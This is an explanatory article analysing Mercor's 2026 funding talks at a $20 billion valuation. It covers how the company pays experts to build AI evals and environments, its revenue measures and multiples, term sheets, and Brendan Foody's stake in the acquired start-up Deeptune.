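# Mercor's 2026 funding talks at a $20 billion valuation

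## Mercor's business and the $10 billion round of October 2025

Mercor is a San Francisco company that pays doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to train and test AI models. In July 2026 it was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double that of the previous October, as Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Co-founder Brendan Foody (2026) announced the resulting $750 million round at that valuation on 10 November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

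### What Mercor sells

Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, friends from a high-school debate team, started the company in 2023 to place engineers abroad with firms. Their first client agreed to pay $500 a week for a developer. Mercor paid the developer roughly 70% of that and kept the rest, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Meet the world’s youngest self-made billionaire, who skipped finals*. The main customers are now AI laboratories and many of the workers are specialists, but the company still makes its money from the difference between what a client pays and what a worker gets.

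According to Quinn's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a lab that wants its model to draft better legal briefs can go to Mercor, whose software reads résumés, interviews applicants and decides whom to take on. The venture capital firm Felicis, which had invested in Mercor, published the profile. For a programming job, Mercor might recruit people who have contributed to open-source software, and it also looks at work histories and Google Scholar citations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025).

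The lawyer whom Mercor picks might write a rubric, a marking scheme for one task that sets out what a good brief must contain and what would make it fail. Or the lawyer might grade the model's attempts against an existing rubric. A set of tasks with rubrics is called an "eval". A lab can use an eval to test how far a model falls short of a practising lawyer, and also to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well, so somebody has to decide what counts as a good score. Foody argues, according to Quinn, that models can now learn almost anything for which a good eval exists, which makes evals the bottleneck. He is describing a product he sells, but the labs' spending suggests that they at least partly agree.

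Mercor also publishes its own exam for AI models, called APEX. At the time of Roytburg's article, it had 200 tasks drawn from the work of bankers, lawyers, consultants and physicians. The models it ranks come from the same labs that buy Mercor's services, which is a fairly clear conflict of interest. USVC's *Investing in Mercor*, a page on which a fund with a small stake in the company explains its purchase to the public, presents this arrangement as one of Mercor's strengths.

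Most of the experts work by the hour. The offer states an hourly rate and a weekly cap, and a desktop application called Insightful records the time, according to Mercor's help page for experts, *Contracts*. The week runs from Saturday to Friday, Indian time, and Mercor pays for it the following Wednesday, after reviewing the logs and removing hours that look idle or off-task. Poor work does not reduce the pay for hours already worked, but it can keep the expert from getting later projects. Some projects pay by the piece, but only after Mercor has approved every assigned item, and these contracts can end without notice if the customer changes its plans. The payments company Stripe handles cross-border transfers.

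Mercor, in turn, bills the lab. In May 2026, two of the company's engineers described the steps involved in *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026): a contract, a record of the work, a price for it, a ledger entry and an invoice. They acknowledged that project leads still recorded some finished tasks in spreadsheets outside the platform and issued the bonuses by hand. Before every billing cycle, accountants also spent a good deal of time checking amounts across tables that did not share a common source. This doesn't mean that the totals are wrong, but it is relevant because Mercor's valuation rests so heavily on its latest month's sales.

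By then Mercor was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 people a week, or roughly $470 per person per week. USVC, citing Foody, puts the average rate at around $100 an hour, so a typical active expert would be working about five hours a week, and for most of them this looks like a side job.

### Revenue and valuation

Sources differ on how Mercor charges AI labs. SiliconANGLE reported that the company's website described a flat percentage fee, while USVC describes an hourly finder's fee and a matching rate on top of the expert's earnings. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of financial documents that the news site The Information had seen.

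Put invented numbers on the lawyer. Twenty hours at $100 earn the lawyer $2,000, and the lab pays Mercor $3,000 for them. Two measures of revenue follow:

- **Gross revenue** is everything customers pay Mercor, before it pays its contractors. Here it is $3,000.
- **Retained revenue** is what Mercor keeps after paying them. Here it is $1,000, and out of it Mercor still has to cover salaries, software and rent.

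The revenue figures in the press are nearly always gross. They are also usually a **run rate**, meaning one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If the lab's bills come to $12,000 in March, the run rate is $144,000, even if the lab orders nothing in April. Press reports and investors often call Mercor's figure "annualized recurring revenue" or "ARR". The term comes from software subscriptions, where customers have agreed to keep paying, so it makes the revenue of a business that bills for hours worked sound more dependable than it is.

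A **valuation** is the price that investors put on a whole company when they buy part of it. If someone pays $10 million for a tenth of a bakery chain, the chain's valuation is $100 million, although nobody has offered $100 million for it. Because the $10 million goes to the chain itself, the valuation can either exclude the new cash (the **pre-money valuation**, $90 million) or include it (the **post-money valuation**, $100 million). At a pre-money valuation of $100 million, the same $10 million would buy only about 9% of the chain.

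### From $250 million to $2 billion

Mercor reached a run rate of $1 million before it took any money from investors. General Catalyst, a venture firm, then led a first round of $3.6 million in 2023. The lead investor negotiates a round's price and terms and usually invests the most. Three larger rounds followed by October 2025, and USVC gives a post-money valuation for each.

| Round | Date | Raised | Post-money valuation | Share of company sold | Lead investor |
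|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | September 2024 | $30 million | $250 million | 12% | Benchmark |
| Series B | February 2025 | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% | Felicis |
| Series C | October 2025 | $350 million | $10 billion | 3.5% | Felicis |

The share of the company sold in each round is the amount raised divided by the valuation, which assumes that all of the money bought new stock. On that assumption, the founders and early backers gave up a smaller share each time, while the company raised more cash.

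The Series B raised Mercor's valuation eightfold in five months. Foody said that investors approached the company unprompted and that the deal came together in two weeks. General Catalyst, DST Global, Benchmark and Menlo Ventures joined Felicis in the round. Foody expected $7 million in revenue and $1 million in profit that month, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI Startup Led by 21-Year-Old Thiel Fellow Lands $2 Billion Valuation* (2025). That monthly revenue implies an annual run rate of $84 million.

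That article described Mercor as a hiring start-up and compared it with ZipRecruiter and HireVue, but Mercor's business had already changed. On the same day, Foody (2025) wrote in *Announcing Mercor's Series B* that the company's current focus was contracting experts "to help advance the frontier of AI" and that its staff included a former head of human data operations at OpenAI.

The change had begun in August 2023, when the founders, then college students, met the founding team of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. According to Quinn, xAI was not yet ready to buy human training data, but the meeting convinced the three founders that labs would soon need many skilled people. Mercor then agreed to hire more than 1,000 engineers for Scale AI, at the time the best-known supplier of labelled data. The engineers complained of missed pay and a badly run platform, so Mercor bypassed Scale and within a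 couple of months was working directly with Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, and with a leading lab. Quinn's account is the one that Mercor and its investor give, and it does not include Scale's side.

### Why demand grew in 2025

Two things were pulling customers towards Mercor in 2025, and they are hard to separate.

One was a change in what the labs needed. Earlier data work was mostly simple and cheap, such as marking up images or choosing the better of two answers. Felicis, in *Investing in Mercor*, argued that the labs had used up the public text on the web, so data had become scarce. Foody told Quinn, more narrowly, that no large body of text online sets out exactly what a model should do in law, banking or consulting, so people have to write it. Felicis and Foody both profit if this is true, but OpenAI, which had no such interest, gave a similar account. A spokesperson told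 Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, that OpenAI was building models that reason through problems and agents that carry out tasks, and had concluded over six to twelve months that Scale could not supply the expertise this took. An unnamed source told Metz that OpenAI had come to rely more on newer suppliers, including Mercor.

The other was Meta's June 2025 deal with Scale, in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A lab that buys training data often has to show the supplier its own data and unreleased products, so Meta's rivals now worried about what Meta might learn through Scale. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million there that year but decided to leave, according to *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a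 Reuters story published by Ada Derana. Reuters' sources also said that Microsoft was pulling back and that xAI wanted to leave.

Foody described "a huge influx of demand" from customers leaving Scale, as Johnivan (2025) reported in *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta*. Among Mercor's competitors, the head of Handshake told Reuters that demand had tripled overnight, and the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Foody told Reuters that many labs now wanted to hire their data workers in-house to keep the data secure. Mercor could sell recruiting technology to these labs, but a lab that runs its own workforce has less need of a middleman in the long run.

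No public figure shows how much the Scale deal added to Mercor's sales, and the timing gives only weak support to the idea that it was the main cause of their growth. SiliconANGLE, citing TechCrunch, put the run rate at $100 million in March 2025 and over $450 million in early September, and suggested that former Scale customers might explain part of the rise. That is a little under 30% growth a month, compared with the more than 51% Foody had claimed in February, well before the Meta deal. Fast growth is harder to sustain as a company gets larger, so the slowdown does not show that the Scale customers were unimportant. They may well be the reason growth stayed as high as it did. But Mercor was growing very fast before any of them left Scale, and OpenAI had started moving away from Scale before Meta's purchase because of the expertise it needed.

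### How the price reached $10 billion

Mercor reportedly first targeted a valuation of $8 billion for its next round, four times its February valuation. TechCrunch's sources, as cited by SiliconANGLE, said that by September Mercor had received several offers at $10 billion or above for a $100 million round, and that it was in discussions with the investors who had made them. Foody denied in a statement that there were any such discussions.

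Seven weeks later, on 27 October, Foody (2025) announced in *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy* that Mercor had raised a $350 million Series C at a $10 billion valuation, five times its Series B valuation. The valuation matched the September reports, but the sum raised was three and a half times what they had mentioned. The public record does not establish whether the September denial was accurate at the time or reflected the usual reticence of a company in the middle of a negotiation.

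Felicis led the round again, and Benchmark and General Catalyst also returned. The only new investor in Foody's announcement was Robinhood Ventures, an investment arm of the brokerage Robinhood. The announcement did not mention USVC, which has a $2 million position from the round, or about 0.02% of the company, held through a special purpose vehicle (a company set up to own a single investment).

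Felicis, which led the round, already owned Mercor stock, and a higher valuation raised the value of that stock on paper. Its willingness to invest at a $10 billion valuation is therefore weaker evidence of Mercor's worth than a new investor's would be. But an existing investor has usually seen more of a company's accounts than outsiders have, and Felicis was investing new money of its own. If TechCrunch's sources were right, the offers reported in September suggest that other investors also thought Mercor was worth that much.

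Foody said the money would go towards a larger network of experts, better matching of people to projects, and faster delivery. Contrary Research puts Mercor's annual revenue run rate at $450 million at the time of the round, while Quinn says it had reached $500 million in September. Both figures appear to be gross, and the Series C valuation of $10 billion was 20 to 22 times those run rates.

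## What was reported in July 2026

Reports of a valuation twice that of the Series C came out within a single week, nine months after that round. In a post on X, Foody said that Mercor's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, twice the level of four months earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) repeated this self-reported figure on 9 July, alongside a Bloomberg report that Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion.

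Bloomberg attributed its report to unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, these people said Mercor had told prospective investors that it had already received at least one term sheet at a $20 billion valuation. The talks were preliminary, and the round might still fall through or close on other terms. Bloomberg therefore had the news of the term sheet third-hand, from people who knew what Mercor had told investors. Having several sources makes it more likely that Mercor said this, but adds little evidence that it was true, since all of them may have been relying on Mercor.

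On 10 July, *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026), published in the Mexican edition of Forbes, added that Mercor wanted to raise $500 million at the $20 billion valuation and expected to close the round by the end of the month. The headline and summary attribute neither figure to anyone. Forbes also estimated that the round would leave each of the three co-founders with a fortune of $4.3 billion.

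The valuation reported in July proved correct, but the date and amount did not. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* described the round as still under discussion in August, and the $750 million that Foody announced in November was 50% more than the target Forbes had reported. Reports before the Series C had also been right about the valuation and too low on the amount. Two rounds are limited evidence of a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that a company usually settles the price early with one lead investor, and the amount can grow as others ask to join.

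### What a term sheet commits anyone to

A term sheet is a short document that sets out the main terms an investor is offering. It states how much the investor will put in and at what valuation, which together fix the price per share. It also covers what holders of the new shares receive if the company is sold or shuts down, who gets a board seat, and which decisions need the investor's consent. Most term sheets also give the investor a right to buy into later rounds and list the conditions the company must meet before it receives the money.

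Hardly anything in a term sheet is binding. The usual exceptions, once both sides have signed, are a promise to keep the terms confidential and a "no-shop" clause, which stops the company from seeking competing offers for a month or two. Often a clause on who pays the lawyers is binding too. The price and the amount invested can still change while the investor reviews the company's accounts, contracts and legal disputes. At Mercor, that review would have covered lawsuits over a data breach in March and billing records that its own engineers had described as partly kept in spreadsheets. An investor that dislikes what it finds can ask for a lower price or withdraw. Most signed term sheets do lead to a deal, mainly because founders stop taking offers from venture firms that often back out.

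| Stage | What exists | Who can still back out |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal offer | A price that someone named in a call or meeting | Either side, at almost no cost |
| Term sheet received | A written offer that the company has not signed | Either side, and the offer may expire |
| Term sheet signed | An agreed outline, with binding confidentiality and no-shop clauses | Either side, at some cost to its reputation |
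| Purchase agreement signed | A contract for a fixed number of shares at a fixed price | Neither side, unless a closing condition fails |
| Round closed | Cash in the company's account and shares in the investor's name | Nobody |

In venture deals, the purchase agreement and the closing often fall on the same day.

Bloomberg reported that Mercor had received a term sheet, and there is some reason to think Mercor had not yet signed it. A company that has accepted confidentiality and no-shop clauses normally cannot quote the offer to rival bidders. This evidence is weak, though, because these clauses often let a company approach investors who would join the same round behind the lead, and Mercor may have been talking to those investors.

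### From the term sheet to a $20 billion company

It is easy to slide from "Mercor has a term sheet at $20 billion" to "Mercor is worth $20 billion". The step needs four premises:

1. The term sheet existed and Mercor described it accurately.
2. Mercor could actually close a round at that price.
3. What one investor will pay is a fair measure of what the company is worth.
4. The price of the new shares, multiplied by the number of all shares, gives the value of the whole company.

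Mercor was the original source for the term sheet's existence, and it stood to gain from being believed, because investors who hear of a rival offer have a reason to match it quickly. The founders also stood to gain on paper. If Forbes's figure of $4.3 billion each counted only their Mercor shares, each founder would own about 21.5% of the company, and the move from a $10 billion valuation to $20 billion would be worth roughly $2 billion to each of them. However, there is no evidence that Mercor planted the story, and Bloomberg's sources could just as well have been investors who had heard the pitch.

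A company's ability to bluff is also limited. An investor about to commit a large sum can ask to see the competing offer, and lying about it to people buying the company's shares can amount to securities fraud. The competing offer probably existed. The final valuation is consistent with that, but it would also be consistent with other investors matching an offer that never existed.

In July, there was little public evidence on whether a round would close at a $20 billion valuation. An announcement in November settled the question, whether or not the July bidder invested.

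The weakest premise is that one investor's price measures the company's worth. Suppose ten investors study Mercor. Nine value it between $10 billion and $15 billion, and the tenth values it at $20 billion. Mercor was reportedly selling $500 million of stock, or about 2.5% of the company, so it needs only the tenth investor. The price then reflects the most optimistic opinion in the group. The other nine can't push it down, because sceptics of a private company can only decline to buy, and nobody outside the talks sees them do it. If Mercor were listed, they could sell any shares they held or bet against the stock.

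The bid is still evidence, because the bidder, like Felicis in 2025, would be risking its own money. Bloomberg reported "at least one" offer, so there may have been others at the same price.

The final premise, that all shares are equal, is false in venture deals. New investors normally get preferred stock with a **liquidation preference**, a right to take a set sum from a sale of the company before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose an investor pays $500 million for 2.5% of Mercor, with a preference equal to that sum. If Mercor is later sold for only $5 billion, the investor can take back its $500 million instead of 2.5% of the sale price, which would be $125 million. This protection makes a preferred share worth more than an ordinary one, so valuing every share at the new investor's price overstates the company's total value.

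A larger liquidation preference can raise the headline valuation further. If the investor were entitled to twice what it put in, a sale at $10 billion would pay it $1 billion, doubling its money even though the company sold for half the agreed valuation. On those terms, an investor who privately thought Mercor was worth $12 billion might agree to a $20 billion valuation. The protection has limits, since preferred stock usually converts to common stock when a company goes public.

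The July reports did not give Mercor's liquidation preference terms. Investors in American venture deals almost always get a preference equal to their investment, and a company growing this fast would not normally have to offer more. If Mercor's terms were standard in both rounds, the $10 billion and $20 billion valuations both somewhat overstate what the whole company is worth, but they are still roughly comparable.

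The term sheet supports only the narrower claim that, by early July, at least one investor had probably offered in writing to buy a small part of Mercor at a $20 billion valuation. The offer most likely included some protection if the company later sold for much less. A written offer is much stronger evidence than a rumour of interest, and it gave other investors a price to match or turn down.

### The Deeptune purchase

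On the day of Bloomberg's report, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a New York start-up that makes environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is a place where a model can practise a job. *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (Foody, 2026) lists its three parts: the software in which the work happens, the tasks, and the "verifiers" that check whether the model has completed them.

Deeptune builds copies of business software for training AI agents. Over two years its staff recreated hundreds of applications, from spreadsheets to the sales software Salesforce. A rubric is enough to mark a legal brief, but training an agent to find the client's file, draft the brief, send it to the right partner and log the hours also requires software for the agent to work in. No law firm would want an agent making mistakes in its real system while it learns, and in a copy the agent can fail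 repeatedly without touching anyone's data. Mercor was already a Deeptune customer, and its experts already wrote tasks and verifiers.

*AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed full replicas of office software to train their agents. If the labs were shifting their spending to these complete environments, a new investor might well have worried that a company supplying only experts would provide just one part of the product, and that whoever built the environments could get experts from a competitor. After buying Deeptune, Mercor could sell the complete environments itself.

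Mercor might also keep more of what it bills. It has to pay a lawyer for every hour of work, whereas a simulated sales system, once built, can serve many training runs and perhaps several customers. Neither company has disclosed the price of the deal. Without that and Deeptune's sales, outsiders can't tell whether the purchase added more to Mercor's value than it cost.

Foody's account of what holds AI back had changed along with Mercor's product. He had earlier told Quinn that evals were the bottleneck, but in July he wrote that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves". Both times, he named something that Mercor sold or was about to sell. He may still be right, and Mercor's environment strategy at least predates the fundraising reports. In February, Mercor bought Sepal AI, another company that builds training environments, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026),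 a notice from Orrick, the law firm that advised Mercor.

Foody also told Lazarus that week that Mercor already led the market in these environments and that its customers included all of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, except Tesla. These claims need more caution. Meta, one of the seven, had indefinitely suspended its work with Mercor after the March breach, according to Bloomberg.

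### Foody's stake in Deeptune

Foody was already an investor in Deeptune when Mercor, the company he runs, agreed to buy it. He was among the individuals who put their own money into Deeptune's $43 million round, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, in March, between three and four months before the agreement. He told Lazarus that an acquisition had been "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for the investment. In his announcement, he writes that he met Deeptune's founder, Tim Lupo, two years earlier and became an early investor because he admired Lupo's conviction about environments. Both can be true, but only the remark to Lazarus indicates that he was already thinking of a purchase when he invested.

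Foody has a conflict of interest because, as Mercor's co-founder, he should want Mercor to pay as little as possible for Deeptune, but as a Deeptune shareholder he gains if Mercor pays more.

Foody probably had little financial incentive to let Mercor overpay for Deeptune. He would gain from an overpayment only if he owned a larger share of Deeptune than of Mercor, and the Forbes estimate implies that he owned about a fifth of Mercor. If he held 1% of Deeptune, a generous guess for an individual in a round of that size, each $1 million overpaid would bring him $10,000 and reduce the value of his Mercor shares by about $215,000.

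That arithmetic does not settle the question, partly because the size of Foody's stake is not public. If he bought the shares because he expected Mercor to acquire Deeptune, other Mercor shareholders could fairly ask why Mercor did not buy them itself and keep any gain. The usual safeguard is for the executive to disclose the interest and stay out of the vote, while directors with no stake in the target approve the price.

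It is unknown whether Mercor did this. The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* noted that public reporting had not established whether the board or outside investors reviewed Foody's stake before the deal closed. SiliconANGLE and Lazarus described the purchase as complete, but Foody wrote that Mercor "will acquire" Deeptune, so on 9 July there may still have been time for a review. Deeptune's law firm, Fenwick, later published a notice of the sale that does not mention the stake, though such notices rarely cover such matters. Foody was open about his investment, but neither he nor Mercor appears to have said publicly whether anyone else at the company approved the deal with it in mind.

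## The revenue multiple that $20 billion implies

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by a measure of its yearly revenue. A café that takes in $500,000 a year and sells for $1 million has a multiple of 2. Investors use revenue multiples when a company is growing too fast for its current profit to be a good guide to its value. In July 2026 there were several measures of Mercor's yearly revenue, and $20 billion was between 7 and 54 times revenue, depending on which was used.

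The $20 billion valuation reported in July is about 10 times Mercor's annualised gross revenue, which Foody said passed $2 billion in June. Contractors receive 60 to 70% of what customers pay, according to Outlook Business, which leaves Mercor with 30 to 40%, or $600 million to $800 million a year at June's pace. The Next Web divided the valuation by that range, got a multiple of 25 to 33, and called it aggressive but not unheard of for such fast growth.

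The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, based on financial documents. Doubling that gives annualized revenue of $1.23 billion and a multiple of about 16.

| Measure of yearly revenue | Calculation | Result | Multiple at $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross run rate, June 2026 | June revenue (about $167 million) × 12 | $2 billion | 10 |
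| Retained run rate, June 2026 | 30 to 40% of $2 billion | $600 million to $800 million | 25 to 33 |
| Gross revenue, first half doubled | $614 million × 2 | $1.23 billion | 16 |
| Retained revenue, first half doubled | 30 to 40% of $1.23 billion | $370 million to $490 million | 41 to 54 |
| Gross run rate forecast for the end of 2026 | Mercor's own forecast | $2.8 billion | 7 |

Mercor gave investors the forecast in the last row, according to 茄子. That account also describes the $20 billion as a post-money valuation, so it includes the $500 million that Mercor then hoped to raise. Excluding that money lowers the multiple from 10 to 9.75, a small change compared with the other differences.

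These multiples are all calculated correctly, but they differ depending on whether one treats June or the whole half-year as the better guide to annual revenue, and whether one counts the money that Mercor passes on to contractors.

### June against the half-year

A run rate of $2 billion means that Mercor billed about $167 million in June ($2 billion ÷ 12). That leaves $447 million of the $614 million for January to May, or about $89 million a month. June was therefore about 86% above the average of the previous five months. Annualising those five months instead gives $1.07 billion and a multiple of nearly 19.

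A growing company's latest month should be above its average, but steady growth explains only part of this gap. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by a research firm that covers private companies, estimates a run rate of $760 million at the end of 2025, or $63 million for December. Reaching $167 million in June from there would take steady growth of 17.5% a month. Mercor would then have billed about $694 million over the half-year, $80 million more than it did. Growth must therefore have been slower than 17.5% for much of the period and much faster near the end.

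This conclusion depends on Sacra's estimate for December, but it would change only if that estimate were far too high. Steady growth would produce $614 million only if December's run rate were about $525 million, barely above Quinn's figure for September.

A late jump could have several causes. Meta's suspension of its work with Mercor may have held revenue down in the spring, or one lab may have placed a large order in June. Sacra's *Mercor Revenue Linked to Training Cycles* describes billings rising fast when a lab begins a new push on reasoning and Mercor puts thousands of doctors, lawyers or scientists on hourly projects. Billings can fall as fast when the lab pauses a training run or changes its priorities. Mercor's partly manual bookkeeping could also contribute, because entering one month's work in the next would inflate the later month's revenue.

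Annualising a single month's revenue multiplies any one-off revenue in it by twelve. If $30 million of June's revenue came from a project that ended that month, the run rate would include $360 million for that project. Without it, the run rate would be $1.64 billion and the multiple would be about 12.

It is also unclear what period Foody annualised. A single month is the usual basis, as The Information noted in a 2025 newsletter about Mercor. If Foody instead multiplied revenue from a strong final week of June by 52, June as a whole brought in less than $167 million, and the earlier months brought in more.

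There is still a good case for using the run rate, because the half-year total includes January, when Mercor was much smaller, and an investor buying in July gets the company at its current size. Mercor's forecast of $2.8 billion by December required growth of just under 6% a month, about a third of the first-half pace. If revenue had climbed steadily to that level, it would have totaled about $1.22 billion in the second half and about $1.84 billion for all of 2026. The full-year multiple would then be 11, much closer to the run-rate multiple than to the 16 that comes from doubling first-half revenue.

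So the run rate was a reasonable guide to 2026 revenue only if June's level held, which nobody outside the company could tell in July. Sacra's later estimate indicates that it did, with the run rate at $3 billion by the end of October.

Descriptions of Mercor often confuse its run rate with revenue already earned. The page for a podcast interview with Foody, 20VC's *Mercor CEO & Co-Founder, Brendan Foody* (2025), describes the company as growing from $1 million to $500 million "in revenue" in 17 months. But in The Information's documents, gross revenue for the first half of 2026 is 70% higher than for all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025 ($614 million ÷ 1.7). Lazarus likewise called the $2 billion figure for June 2026 "annual recurring revenue".

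茄子 presents the 70% as growth over the same half of the previous year, which would mean that Mercor took in $361 million in the first six months of 2025. That can't be right, because Mercor's run rate was $100 million in March of that year and about $450 million in early September.

### When the run rate doubled

Foody said that the run rate had doubled from $1 billion in four months. Summaries of The Information's reporting are vaguer about the starting point. This Week in Startups' *TeraWulf at the door* describes the pace as having doubled "from earlier this same year", and 茄子 writes that it has doubled since the start of the year. The difference matters to a buyer because a company that doubles in two months is growing much faster than one that takes five.

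The half-year total gives a rough estimate of when monthly revenue reached $83 million, a $1 billion annual run rate. The estimate starts from Sacra's $63 million for December and assumes that revenue grew smoothly from $83 million to $167 million in June. If revenue reached $83 million in January, the half-year total would be about $727 million. It would be $680 million with a February date, $633 million with March and $586 million with April. The actual total was $614 million, so March or April fits best.

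Foody's claim is consistent with this test if he counted back four months from early July, when he posted it, to early March. If he counted back from June, the four months begin in February and the total comes out $66 million too high. A doubling since January fits worst. The test assumes smooth growth within each stretch, but Mercor's revenue may well have moved in jumps, so the test can't distinguish a March start from an April one. It does suggest that most of the rise came in the second quarter.

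### How much of the money Mercor keeps

By July Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business. Over 365 days that is $1.46 billion, or 73% of a $2 billion run rate, which is above the 60 to 70% given in the same article. If the contractors' share was 73%, Mercor was keeping $540 million a year, and a $20 billion valuation would be 37 times that amount.

Mercor's gross margin gives a second estimate. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which at Mercor are mostly contractors' pay. It was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. At 33%, contractors receive at most 67% of revenue, which is well within the reported range. On a $2 billion run rate, Mercor would retain $660 million, and the $20 billion valuation would be about 30 times that.

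The most likely reason for the mismatch is timing, since the run rate describes June and the payout figure appeared in July. If contractors were getting 67% of revenue, payouts of $1.46 billion a year would correspond to gross revenue of $2.18 billion. That is only 9% above June's level, and Mercor had recently been growing by more than that in a month. June's margin may also have been below the quarter's average, for instance because Mercor had to offer higher rates to staff a large project quickly. Counting only working days doesn't explain the mismatch, because at 260 days a year the payouts would be 52% of revenue, which is below all the reported shares.

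The best single estimate is therefore a multiple of about 30 on retained revenue. The bottom of The Next Web's range, 25, looks optimistic because it would require contractors to get only 60% of revenue, and both the payouts and the margin imply a higher share.

Mercor told investors to expect its margin to rise to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子, who attributes the increase to greater scale and a changing mix of business. At 46%, a $2.8 billion run rate would leave Mercor $1.29 billion a year, and $20 billion would be under 16 times that. But the margin would have to rise 13 percentage points in about a year, more than twice the six points it had gained since 2025.

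Some evidence suggests that a margin like this is attainable in the industry. Innodata, a listed company that also prepares data for AI developers, told investors on its earnings call that its adjusted gross margin was 49% in the second quarter of 2026, nine points above its target (Innodata, 2026). Adjusted margins leave out some costs, so the comparison slightly favors Innodata. Innodata is also much smaller than Mercor. Its $92 million of revenue for the quarter was about what Mercor billed in an average month from January to May.

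Mercor's customers could also push the margin the other way. Selina's *Mercor*, a newsletter analysis published after the Series C, presents both sides. The optimists expect Mercor to keep taking about 35% because the best experts gather on its platform. The pessimists argue that a middleman dealing with a few powerful companies tends to lose margin. Selina's example is Instacart, which delivers for a fairly small number of grocery chains and keeps about 10% of the money that passes through it. Uber, whose many drivers each have little bargaining power, keeps about 27%. Mercor sells to a handful of labs, and both the labs and the experts also use its competitors. The pessimists seem to have the better general argument, although Mercor's margin has so far gone up.

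### Is gross revenue a fair measure?

Foody defended reporting gross revenue in September 2025, telling TechCrunch that the practice is common and that audit firms recommend it (*AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*).

Under American accounting rules, the answer turns on whether a company is a **principal** or an **agent** in a sale. A principal provides the service itself, or controls it before the customer receives it, and reports the customer's whole payment as revenue. An agent arranges for somebody else to provide the service and reports only its fee. When an outside worker does the job, the company is usually a principal if it has the right to direct that worker to perform the service on its behalf. The rules list three signs that a company has this control:

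- It is the one mainly responsible to the customer for getting the work done and done acceptably.
- It bears the risk of having paid for something that it can't sell or that the customer rejects.
- It is free to set the price.

In the earlier example, a lawyer earns $2,000 for grading legal briefs and the lab pays Mercor $3,000. Mercor recruits the lawyer, sets the pay, and owes it even if the grading is poor. If Mercor has also promised the lab a finished set of graded briefs at a price it sets itself, it looks like a principal, and $3,000 is the right revenue figure.

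In other arrangements, Mercor looks more like an agent. Selina describes dashboards through which labs manage projects and pick experts themselves. If the lab chooses the lawyer, assigns each brief, and pays the lawyer's rate plus a fixed percentage, Mercor has mostly made an introduction and handled the payroll. Mercor also places people directly in jobs for a fee, typically 30% according to Sacra, and only that fee would normally count as revenue. The test applies to each contract, so one company can be a principal in some sales and an agent in others. Foody's defence is plausible for most of Mercor's work, but outsiders would need to see the contracts to confirm it.

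Even if the accounting is right, it doesn't justify a high multiple of gross revenue. Temporary staffing agencies also tend to report gross revenue, for much the same reasons, and the stock market usually values them at less than one year's revenue because investors know that most of the money goes to the workers.

Valuing Mercor on gross revenue can mislead because gross revenue rises with pay, even when Mercor keeps no more money. If the lawyer's pay rises from $2,000 to $3,000 and Mercor still adds $1,000, gross revenue rises from $3,000 to $4,000. An investor who always pays ten times gross revenue would now value this work a third more highly, although Mercor has no more money to spend on salaries, software or dividends. A shift from generalists to surgeons and senior lawyers could inflate Mercor's gross revenue in the same way.

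Sacra argues that payouts of this size make gross revenue a measure of customers' spending through the platform. Uber reports that spending separately as "gross bookings", the total value of rides and deliveries, alongside a much smaller revenue figure, as The Information noted. Uber's revenue was $12.7 billion in one quarter. If it kept 27% of bookings, as Selina estimates, its bookings would have been about $47 billion. Comparing those bookings with another company's revenue would not show the two companies' relative prices.

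Gross revenue shows how fast demand is growing and indicates how much Mercor could lose if a customer fails to pay, since it owes the lawyer $2,000 either way. But any money for investors has to come out of retained revenue, so the multiple of about 30 is more useful for judging the price than the multiple of 10.

### Did the multiple fall after the Series C?

Relative to gross revenue, the July price looked cheaper than the one in October 2025. The valuation had doubled while the run rate had grown from $500 million to $2 billion, so the multiple had fallen from 20 to 10.

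The $500 million figure dates from September, though, and Mercor was growing so fast that it was out of date within weeks. When Mercor announced the Series C, it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or about $548 million a year. Selina estimated a gross run rate of about $840 million by dividing those annual payouts by 65%, the share contractors would receive if Mercor kept 35%. At that run rate, the Series C multiple was 12.

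Selina's 35% was probably too high. Mercor's documents show a 27% margin for 2025, which would have left up to 73% for contractors. At that share, the same payouts imply a run rate of $750 million and a multiple of 13.

The total for 2025 provides an independent check. If Mercor's billings grew steadily between the run rates the press reported, it would have billed roughly $130 million from January to August and $42 million in September. That leaves about $190 million of the year's $361 million for the last three months, or a little over $60 million a month, which is again a run rate of about $750 million. Sacra's estimate of $760 million for the end of the year is close to both results.

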